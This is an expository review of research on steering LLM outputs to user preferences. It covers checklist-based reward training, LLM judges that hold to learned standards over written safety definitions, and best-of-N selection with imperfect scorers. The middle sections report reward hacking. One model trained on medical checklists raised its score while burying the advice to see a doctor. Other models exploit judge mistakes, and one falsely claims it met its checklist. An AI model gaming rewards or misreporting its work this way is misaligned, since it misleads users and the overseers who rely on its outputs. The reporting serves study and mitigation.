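| Judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on all three tests of specific requirements, and no other method improved on the starting model in every column. But the paper's title overstates the result, because Skywork did better on both general tests. A developer who wants answers that most people like might still choose Skywork, but the checklist-trained model is the better choice for a user with several specific wishes. On FollowBench's hardest level, it met every requirement 61.8% of the time, up from 54.4%.

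The fairest comparison is with the judge that had no checklist, because the judge and the number of scores were the same. Splitting the request into items and adding the programs turned a small loss on FollowBench into a four-point gain. The programs' own contribution is harder to explain, because removing them lowered the score on content requirements but raised it on format requirements, which programs check best. These categories are small, so the differences may be mostly noise.

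Checklist training also helped the base version of the model, which had no earlier instruction tuning. Its FollowBench score rose from 38.8% to 51.7%, though ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it more, to 55.8%.

### What each method costs, and what happens to tone

Janus and the checklist-trained model have not been tested against each other, and they started from different base models. Janus was trained on complete answers from a stronger model, including answers it might never have produced itself. Checklist training only makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, so it depends on the model already producing good answers occasionally.

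For Janus, the main cost was the data, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote 197,000 sets of preferences, system messages and answers. Training took about a day. Checklist training took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs, but scoring the answers took nearly four days on the same kind of machine. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the scoring time by more than half, though the model improved less consistently on FollowBench. Smaller projects can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, for which the judge cost about $12. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers also used those prompts to choose the best checkpoint, so the true gain may be smaller.

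Tone is easier to convey in a whole answer than in a list. A gentle message differs from a cold one in its greeting, word choice and rhythm, and Janus could imitate all of these without anyone naming them. A checklist reduces them to a question such as "Is it friendly?", which the judge may not answer as the user would. Even so, checklist training raised the FollowBench style score from 87.3% to 90.7%, slightly above the 89.3% from ArmoRM. The content score rose more, from 60.0% to 66.4%, but it also had more room to improve.

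Some preferences are difficult for both methods. If a user wants a eulogy that sounds like their late grandfather, GPT-4 Turbo cannot write a faithful target response without examples, and the only item a checklist can include is whether the text sounds like him. Xie and colleagues also note that models of this kind depend on preference data that is missing from standard training data and hard to collect.

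### When easy items make up for the important one

In the rent example, the warm message broke the word limit but made up the lost points on tone. Training against a weighted sum can teach a model to make this kind of trade regularly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this in Qwen3-4B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on medical checklists. Its score on detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

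Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone was not the cause. Summing the items gave the model as much credit for an easy reminder to drink fluids as for a correct decision about urgent care. The proposed remedy is to group related items and award points only if the answer meets every item in the group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. In the rent example, if the word limit and the friendly tone were grouped, neither message would earn points because neither is both short and friendly.

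These checklists came from medical datasets, not from users' stated preferences, and the harm did not appear everywhere. When judges compared writing without seeing a checklist, they almost always preferred the trained model, though by a smaller margin in dialogue. Checklist feedback for DPO may also be less exposed to this harm, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs instead of continually optimizing for higher scores.

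A model can also gain reward from the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. Of the items for which the judge had newly given credit, all three models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one. A judge could easily make this mistake on the item that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist, because it combines relevance and tone.

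Some problems remained even with a better judge. Judges who used the checklist still preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise, relevant and accurate. A user who asks for brevity would therefore need it to be an explicit checklist item that the judge applies strictly.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows that a trained model can also learn to claim it met its checklist when it didn't. The model it describes made such claims increasingly often, even when the requested explanation was missing. The researchers rescored these answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each item about content. In the rent example, "Here is a short, friendly reminder" would then get no points for tone unless the message itself was friendly.

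Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step. With Qwen3-8B on science questions, the average score from a stronger judge late in training was 57.4 with half the items left out and 50.4 with the full list. Dropout slowed the decline, but the score still fell from its peak in both cases.

### Training that makes a written preference less effective

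Ordinary training can also undo steerability. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reports that models often keep the default assistant style when a system prompt specifies a different one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training toward one point of view causes this problem. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. The training prompts mentioned neither side, and the model learned to always choose the same one.

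At regular intervals during training, the researchers added a principle to the prompt and told the model to follow it, such as putting personal choice first even if this conflicted with what the model would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed each side when told to. At the start, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 could follow either side on most questions. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt said, even on topics that were not in the training data. They lost more steerability when the KL penalty was weaker. They also lost steerability when answering in their own words, though this happened later in training.

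If the average preferences a reward model was trained on don't suit a user, the user can still write "be concise" in the prompt. These results suggest that enough one-sided training could make such instructions less effective. The experiments covered cultural values and deliberately used a single, extreme training signal, so it is unknown whether a commercial model would become less responsive to a request for brevity.

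Dierking and colleagues also looked for the cause by showing the models a principle and asking which of two answers matched it. The models got this wrong on most questions where steering failed, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures. More training on only these matching questions restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved the trained default. A developer could therefore keep a default style and still train the model to recognise other preferences. Janus's mixture of preferences might prevent the loss, but the experiments did not include it.

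Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build control into the model from the start of pretraining. Their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate input that the conversation cannot overwrite. It resisted hostile prompts that defeated ordinary prompting and steering vectors on similar models. Users can describe what they want in one sentence, but software must translate it into a fixed vocabulary of 844 features. The translation is rough. On new concepts, the cosine similarity between the translated settings and those the researchers had fitted from examples was 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. A preference with no close equivalent in the vocabulary may be lost before the model starts writing.

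## Judges that keep their own standard: an experiment with safety definitions

Checklist scoring and best-of-N both need a scorer that applies the standard in its prompt. A language model acting as a judge has also learned standards in training, and these usually agree with the prompt. When they agree, its verdicts look right whether or not it used the prompt. To find out whether it did, researchers have to write a standard that conflicts with the ones it learned.

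Safety suits this kind of test because developers train models heavily on what counts as unsafe, but different organisations need different rules. A newspaper has to describe violence that a general chatbot might avoid, and a question about wine may be acceptable for a service in one country but not in another. Alloula, Licini and colleagues gave 13 judges several definitions of "unsafe" and counted how many verdicts changed (*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026).

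### Five definitions of "unsafe"

Ten of the judges were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three, including Llama Guard 4, had extra training in safety classification. The main dataset had 779 requests written in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, with harmless ones designed to resemble harmful ones. The researchers repeated the tests on 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, and on 1,000 examples from the public benchmark Sorry-Bench.

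Human annotators recorded which of five sensitive topics each request touched, if any, and whether it went beyond neutral information. The researchers could use these labels to work out the right verdict under a new definition without collecting new judgements.

| Definition in the prompt | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | Left to the judge |
| Base | Anything beyond neutral information on misinformation, self-harm, sex, child abuse, or violence and hate |
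| Variant A | As in the base, except that all sexual content is unsafe and no self-harm content is |
| Variant B | Any mention of the five topics, including neutral information |
| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

For example, "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" is safe under the base definition and unsafe under variant B. The judges had to answer "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" without explaining. Steerability was the share of verdicts that changed when the definition changed from s to s′:

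$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Here f is the judge's verdict on request $x_i$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 otherwise.

### How the verdicts changed

When the base definition was removed, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points and was sometimes slightly higher. Good agreement with the annotators was therefore no evidence that a judge had used the definition. The result does not prove that the judges ignored it, because the definition resembles the policies that AI companies already train on.

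Under the altered definitions, variants A and B, more than 15% of the verdicts on the 779 requests should have changed, but only about 5% did. Accuracy was up to 15 points lower than under the base definition.

The 15% target comes from the human labels, so it isn't exact for any one judge. A judge that already calls neutral information unsafe wouldn't need to change its verdicts under variant B. But such a judge should do well under that variant, and the average balanced accuracy was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

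The ball-sports rule produced very different results. On 240 texts about sports or other subjects, such as photosynthesis, most judges were over 95% accurate. Alloula and colleagues then applied the same rule to the 779 ordinary requests. None of them mentions a ball sport, so every request counts as safe, including the harmful ones. Most judges applied the rule correctly here too, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong. Two of the safety-specific judges also had trouble with the sports rule.

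### "Class 1" and "class 2"

In another version of the test, the prompt never mentioned safety. The judges instead sorted requests into class 1 and class 2, with the same topics and boundaries as before. Steerability more than doubled under both variants but still fell short of the target.

Renaming the answers helped, which suggests that the judges could recognise self-harm content and follow the altered definition. The word "unsafe" seems to make them apply a boundary learned in training, which the written definition does not easily change.

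A changed verdict can still be wrong. The next table gives balanced accuracy on the multilingual dataset, for requests alone and for requests with a model's answer.

| Definition | Material | Safe/unsafe | Class 1/class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | Requests | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Variant A | Requests and answers | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B | Requests | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Variant B | Requests and answers | 68.4% | 49.4% |

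The new labels improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the three datasets. In the last row they reduced accuracy to chance, so relabelling is not a reliable fix.

The two prompts also differed in more than their labels. The class version stated which content in each topic belonged in which class. The safety version described low and high severity for each topic, and the judge had to combine these descriptions with the general rule. The judges were about as accurate with either prompt under the base definition, but this is a weak control because they did as well with no definition. Some of the gain may come from clearer instructions, which also helped the weaker judges in IF-RewardBench.

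### Strong prior beliefs

Alloula and colleagues explain the results in terms of prior beliefs. On their account, a judge first works out what a request is about and how severe it is, then turns that into a verdict. The written definition acts as evidence at the second step, where it competes with what the judge learned in safety training.

Some invented odds show how this could work. If a judge starts out 99 to 1 in favour of calling a neutral question about self-harm safe, and the new definition multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 20, those odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99. That is a probability of 17%, so the verdict stays "safe". If the answers are instead labelled "class 1" and "class 2", the judge starts with even odds, and the same evidence raises the probability of the class that means "unsafe" to 95%.

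A related experiment on the first step fits this account. Explaining the unfamiliar slang or events in the English requests raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). Verdicts also changed more often for requests with rare words, where the judges presumably had weaker beliefs about the meaning.

The ball-sports result is harder to explain this way. A judge should be very confident that tennis is safe and that a plainly harmful request is not, yet most judges accepted a rule that reversed both. Perhaps judges treat the altered definitions as an ordinary safety policy because they look so much like one, while the sports rule clearly does not. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, explicitly stating how a standard differs from the usual one may help, as in "Neutral information also counts as unsafe here".

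It is also unclear whether writing a critique first would have helped the judges adapt better. Steerability varied between judges and was unrelated to their accuracy. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Both date from late 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

### Evidence that judges do adapt

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much larger effects. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions, together with a strict or a lenient policy on the same risks. The strict policy counted any violation, while the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe.

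Two differences between the experiments help explain their seemingly contradictory results. Loosening a whole policy is a simple change, while variant A made one topic stricter and another more lenient. Weng and colleagues also sampled 300 records from ASSEBench, the benchmark behind this test, choosing them so that the strict and lenient human labels differed on half. Judges' verdicts are easier to change on borderline cases like these.

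They also found that reordering the policy changed some verdicts, even though its meaning stayed the same. Moving its exceptions from the middle to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. For the largest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, the reordering changed no more verdicts than a rerun did, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

A scorer can also learn to adapt. RewardAnything, which Yu and colleagues trained to follow written principles, did about as well as GPT-4.1 on RABench. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that reads example comparisons in its prompt instead of a written rule. On tests of safety and helpfulness, it followed reversed preferences more closely as it was given more examples of them, which an ordinary reward model with fixed preferences cannot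 do.

### From safety to style and content

Judges do favor some styles over others, but the safety result probably overstates the problem for preferences such as "concise". Developers have good reasons to make safety boundaries hard to move with a prompt, and few reasons to do the same for length or tone.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured models' default preferences and how far a written profile could override them. They tested four judges and two ordinary reward models on pairs of responses that differed in style (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth), in the values they expressed, or in both. Without a profile, five of the six favoured longer answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured shorter ones.

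With only the relevant preferences in the prompt, the best scorers chose correctly over 99% of the time. With the user's full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and four about style, none exceeded about 75%. The 99% figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only pairs that GPT-4.1 judged correctly from the relevant preferences. The drop still shows that a scorer able to follow a preference may fail to pick it out of a long description. A system that stores many facts about a user should therefore give the scorer only the ones relevant to the question.

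When one response matched the user's preferred style and the other matched the user's values, the scorers favoured the style match by 33 percentage points. Ghate and colleagues had not specified which should take priority. A request for warmth or brevity may therefore be easier to enforce than a preference about content, so a user who cares more about content should state that priority.

### Reading the scale upside down

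A written standard often includes a scale, such as 1 for very poor and 5 for excellent. The numbers are only labels, so a judge that follows the text should give equivalent scores if the scale is reversed, with 1 for excellent and 5 for very poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026).

They kept the criteria the same and reversed only the numbers. To compare the results, they subtracted each reversed score from 6, so that a 1 became a 5, and counted how often it equalled the score on the normal scale. Judges can also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so the researchers ran the normal version twice. The measure of bias is the gap between the two rates of agreement:

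$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

The next table shows four of the judges on SummEval, a set of summaries scored for coherence, consistency and relevance.

| Judge | Same score on repeat | Same score on reversed scale | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

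Reversing the scale affects Gemma more than GPT-5.4, although the two look equally reliable if only the reversed-scale results are considered. Gemma almost always repeats its scores when nothing changes, while most of GPT-5.4's disagreement appears even then. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two points in 30.

These gaps include any difference in score, so a change from 4 to 3 counts as much as one from 5 to 1. They were usually smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the source text, and larger for coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when making an overall judgement, though some of their other criteria do not fit that pattern.

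Averaging scores from the two directions usually brought them closer to human ratings. However, it takes twice as many calls, and averaging two runs in the same direction also reduces random error. In 20 comparisons with the same number of runs, mixing directions never clearly beat both alternatives, two normal runs and two reversed runs. Developers can avoid much of the trouble by making higher numbers mean better. It is easy to write a reversed scale by accident, such as "Rate the length from 1 (ideal) to 5 (far too long)."

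### Human ratings of personalised answers

A judge could follow a user description fully and still be wrong about which answer people would like. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested this by comparing judges with people. The user descriptions came from real chat logs and contained preferences as well as facts such as "the user is a Java developer". Three annotators decided which facts should affect the answer to a new question. Five language models then each wrote one answer using those facts and one without them, and people and judges compared the two.

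The scale ran from 1 (a strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (a strong preference for the personalised one). People rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The table gives the average ratings and each judge's rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with people |
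|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues also trained small reward models on the human ratings, and these reached a correlation of about 0.3, close to the 0.325 correlation among the annotators themselves. The annotators were rating answers on behalf of strangers, so both figures may be low because it is hard to guess what someone else wants. The figures don't measure how well a judge would do if the user had stated a preference and rated the answers.

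The inflated ratings are a clearer fault. All five judges rated personalisation more highly than people did, and several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned the user's traits, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". People were almost indifferent to such phrases. Claude marked them down, which didn't match the human ratings either. REAR similarly favours openings such as "Since you don't enjoy games".

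Judges also used too much of the profile. Each annotator marked about 20% of its facts as relevant to a question, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. For example, an untrained Qwen3-4B selected a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales. Training on human choices corrected this and raised the share of the model's selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

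### Changing the standard to test the judge

Judges are usually tested on how well they agree with people. But a judge that applies one fixed standard can score well on this test without using anyone's preference, as in the example about learning Python.

Agreement can also come from a rule the judge supplied. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared responses on five yes-or-no criteria and were told not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. Some picked one anyway. In all 577 cases where the choice stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped, they chose the response that met more criteria, which the instructions had ruled out. A person might well have made the same choice, but it did not come from the written standard.

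A better test is to change the standard and check whether the verdict changes. To test "concise", a developer can collect pairs of correct answers, one short and one long, and ask the judge to choose between them under several prompts. The results below are invented.

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that should change | Judge with a fixed taste | Judge that follows the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
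| None, run again | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| "Concise" becomes "brief" | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| "Concise" becomes "detailed" | 100% | 8% | 91% |

The judge with a fixed standard looks better in the first two rows because it rarely changes its verdict. Only the last row reveals that its standard is fixed. The first two rows are still necessary because a judge that reacts to any rewording would also change many verdicts in the last row. The test should also include some wrong answers, which should lose to correct ones under every version of the prompt.

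A judge that rarely changes its verdicts when the standard changes may be unable to assess the answers at all. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of a criterion for 1,000 health conversations and kept the answers the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. But when they kept the criterion and swapped an answer that met it for one that broke it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of pairs. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the answers, so some of the pairs may have been faulty. Even so, the main problem was probably that this judge couldn't apply criteria in general, which no rewording of the standard would fix.

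A judge that handles changed answers well but doesn't respond to changed standards is a better candidate for repair. The developer can split the preference into specific questions or replace loaded labels such as "good" and "bad" with neutral ones, then run the test again. It is worth doing this before using the judge for best-of-N, because otherwise the answers would be selected by the judge's standard instead of the user's.

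## When choosing among more samples stops helping: test-time personalization

A judge that responds to the user's standard can still misjudge individual answers. Drawing more samples in best-of-N makes a good answer more likely to appear, but it also gives the judge more chances to overrate a bad one, so whether a 64th sample is worth generating depends mostly on how accurately the judge scores answers.

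In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) measured this on tasks where a model imitates one person's news headlines, research paper titles, abstracts, product reviews or Reddit posts. Qwen3-4B read a few examples of the person's earlier work and wrote up to 30 candidates for each new item. They scored each candidate's quality by its word overlap (ROUGE) with the text the person actually wrote. A perfect scorer would always pick the candidate with the most overlap.

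### Gains that grow as the square root of ln N

Suppose the answers to a question have average quality μ and spread σ, and that outstanding answers are no more common than in a bell curve. Zhang and He prove that the expected quality of the best of N answers is at most

$$\mu + \sigma\, c \sqrt{\ln N}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2}$$

The proof is short. Let M be the largest of the N qualities, measured from the average. For any positive λ, exp(λM) is at most the sum of the same exponential over all N answers, and each term in that sum averages at most exp(λ²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so taking logarithms gives

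$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda \sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

By this formula, going from 4 samples to 64 multiplies the gain by √3, or about 1.7, for 16 times the computation. The formula overstates the gain more when N is small. On an exact bell curve, the best of 4 is 1.03 standard deviations above average and the best of 64 is 2.34, so the gain is multiplied by about 2.3. Zhang and He fitted the constant to their data, and the resulting curve closely matched the results of perfect selection up to 30 samples.

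A real scorer captures only part of this gain. Let ρ be the correlation between its scores and true quality. If an answer scores two standard deviations above average, its quality is on average only 2ρ standard deviations above average, so the result of best-of-N is roughly

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\, \sigma\, c \sqrt{\ln N}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the user gets half of the possible gain. With a correlation of zero, choosing among 64 answers is no better than taking the first one. With a negative correlation, choosing among two or more answers is worse than taking the first.

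This step assumes that the correlation is the same among high-scoring answers as among ordinary ones. Zhang and He acknowledge that it is usually lower among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones best-of-N selects.

### Collapsed users and negative correlations

Zhang and He trained one scorer on everyone's data, and a separate personal scorer for each user. Neither kind came close to perfect selection, and the correlations revealed two ways of failing:

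- **User-level collapse:** the scorer gives nearly the same score to everything written for a particular user. They counted a user as collapsed if the correlation was below 0.1.
- **Query-level reward hacking:** the correlation across the candidates for one question is negative, so the scorer tends to prefer the worse ones.

Let α be the share of users whose scorer has collapsed, and β the share of the remaining questions with a negative correlation. The average result is then

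$$\bar U(N) \approx \bar\mu + (1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\bar\rho_+ - \beta|\bar\rho_-|\big]\,\bar\sigma\, c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where ρ̄₊ is the average correlation on the questions where it is positive, and ρ̄₋ the average where it is negative. The part in square brackets is the effective correlation.

Suppose no users have collapsed, 40% of questions have a correlation of −0.3, and the rest have +0.4. The effective correlation is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. If only 10% of questions have the negative correlation, the effective correlation is 0.33. By the formula, a scorer at 0.12 would need almost 36,000 samples to match what a scorer at 0.33 achieves with four. If a quarter of the users have also collapsed, the 0.33 drops to 0.25.

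On research paper titles, the pooled scorer had a negative correlation on 46% of questions, and its choices were no better than random. On product reviews, the personal scorers collapsed for 25% of users, though that is only five people out of 20. The pooled scorer collapsed for none and did better overall, even though it had no information about individual taste.

A random scorer would have a negative correlation on about half of the questions, so the 46% may only mean that the pooled scorer was close to random on titles. With around 17 distinct titles to choose from, chance correlations could also be fairly large. The evidence of harm is clearer for headlines. In one version of that task, random choice gave an overlap of 0.376, while the pooled scorer's choices gave only 0.316.

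Collapse was usually more common among users whose candidates were all of similar quality. Training penalised the squared error of each prediction, and for such users a scorer can keep that error small by always predicting the average.

### A scorer that also predicts its uncertainty

Zhang and He repaired the personal scorers by having them predict a variance s² along with each score m. If y is the true overlap, the new training loss is

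$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2 + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

When a prediction is wrong by 0.2, the loss is −0.30 if the scorer gave an uncertainty of s = 0.1 and −0.79 if it gave s = 0.4. Lower is better, so the larger s is preferable here. The order reverses when the error is only 0.02, with losses of −2.28 for s = 0.1 and −0.92 for s = 0.4. The scorer therefore learns to give a larger s to examples it cannot predict, which reduces their influence on training. A second loss term trains it to rank the good candidates correctly. The system uses only m when it chooses an answer.

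Across the five tasks, the average share of collapsed users fell from 15% to zero, and the share of questions with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. The effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. With 30 samples, the repaired scorer closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection, depending on the task and the policy model's prompt. It did best on product reviews, where the overlap was 0.259 for random selection, 0.278 for the original personal scorer, 0.337 for the repaired scorer and 0.352 for perfect selection.

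The size of the gain on headlines is less clear because the paper uses different random baselines. The repaired scorer's overlap of 0.179 is 39% above random choice in one comparison and 15.5% above it in another.

The repair also needs a lot of data, and the experiments used the people with the longest writing histories. When a headline scorer had only a tenth of its training data, as it might for someone with a short history, drawing 30 samples instead of five did not help. The overlap was 0.134 with five samples and 0.130 with 30, close to the 0.128 of random choice.

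### Word overlap as the measure of quality

None of these users stated a preference. The trained scorers were prompted only to judge how good a headline was for the article, so they had to learn each user's taste from examples. In a test that came closer to using a written preference, Qwen3-4B received a description of the user's style and compared headlines two at a time in a knockout tournament of 30. Its choices agreed with the overlap measure 49.9% of the time, which is about chance.

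That does not prove that a judge can't use a description of someone's style. In one example from the data, the real headline was "Prince Harry Scores A New Job, Says Goodbye To His Pilot Uniform". "Harry Swaps the Cockpit for a Desk" has a similar tone but shares hardly any words with it, so the measure would give it a low score. A stronger judge read the person's past headlines and scored each candidate from 1 to 10. Its scores also had almost no correlation with word overlap (0.10), yet it placed the real headline among its top five of 30 in 35% of cases, twice the rate expected by chance. It may have recognised the person's style, or only that a professional had written the headline.

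Zhang and He also scored the chosen headlines by similarity of meaning instead of shared words. The repaired scorer still did best and the pooled scorer still did worse than random choice, so the failures are not limited to the shared-word measure. Under both measures, the ideal is the one text the person happened to write.

The formula doesn't depend on where the preference came from. If a user asks for brevity and the scorer rates detailed answers higher, the correlation will be negative on many questions, as it was for the average-taste scorer in the invented case. Giving the scorer the preference helps to the extent that it raises the correlation.

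### A judge with the grader's own rubric

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, got much better results from best-of-N. They used 400 science and medicine questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B generated the candidate answers. A larger judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B, used the question and the whole rubric to score one answer at a time from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the chosen answer on each item of the same rubric.

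Choosing among samples beat using a single answer in all 32 combinations of policy model, judge, subject and number of samples. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with 40. Given the gain with four samples, the square-root formula predicts a gain of 12.7 points with 40, and the exact bell-curve calculation predicts 16.4. The gains therefore grew about as fast as they would if the scorer's correlation stayed constant, and they showed no sign of declining by 40 samples.

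They also tested revision. The judge read the answer and the rubric and chose up to three general faults from a list of eight, such as missing reasoning or an unaddressed part of the question. It then wrote concrete feedback on those faults in a separate call, without the rubric, and the policy model rewrote its answer once. This raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Qwen3-30B's feedback helped more than GPT-OSS-20B's every time.

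One round of revision achieves the larger gains with only two answers from the policy model. These gains may partly reflect the judge's own knowledge, because a judge with 30 billion parameters can point out facts that a model with 1.5 billion would never have produced. Best-of-N can't add such facts. In PRS, the policy model wrote its own critiques, which helped less consistently.

Beam search was the least reliable method. It works line by line like REAR's tree search, except that the judge scores each partial answer by how likely it is to lead to a good answer, and the search keeps only the few with the highest scores overall. The table gives scores with Qwen3-30B as the judge, which beat GPT-OSS-20B in every case.

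| Policy model and subject | One ordinary answer | 4 versions, keep 1 | 8 versions, keep 2 | 20 versions, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

On science questions, Llama did worse with beam search than with one ordinary answer, even at the largest budget. The judge must predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, and when the system keeps only one unfinished answer, it can't recover from a wrong prediction. Keeping more of them reduces that risk. REAR's tree search avoided the problem on PrefEval.

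These results look so different from Zhang and He's mainly because the judge was given the same question-specific rubric that determined the final grade, while the personal scorers had to infer a person's taste from old texts and then predict the wording of a new one. The policy models were also small, which left more room for improvement. And since both the judge and the grader were language models, they may have shared some mistakes that a person would have noticed.

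Written preferences fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how specific they are. "Concise, with a source for each main claim" gives the judge most of what it needs, so extra samples should help. If the preference is "something in my usual style", the judge has to infer what the user wants, much as the scorers had to from old headlines.

### Correlation within one question

All of this depends on the correlation among answers to the same question. Developers often report a correlation that pools answers to many questions instead. Landesberg (2026) measured both in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Arena and four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the reference scores came from an earlier project.

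The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within a prompt was 0.27. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. These differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge whose scores reflect them looks accurate, but they don't help it choose between four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

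This share should roughly equal ρ, the correlation within a prompt, because in Zhang and He's formula a real scorer's gain is ρ times a perfect scorer's gain. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on a sample of 500 prompts fits that prediction well.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
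| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all of them 85 out of 100, the system has to choose at random, and the expected quality is 0.74.

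Asking the judge which of two answers is better avoids most ties. In best-of-2, this raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%, though some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. It did not help in a stricter best-of-4 test where the judge compared every pair. The share fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1 mini (100 prompts) and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). Averaging several scores for each answer is a safer way to break ties. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer raised selection accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. A simulation that rescored only the top two answers, and only when they were close, kept 87% of that benefit with 23% of the extra scoring.

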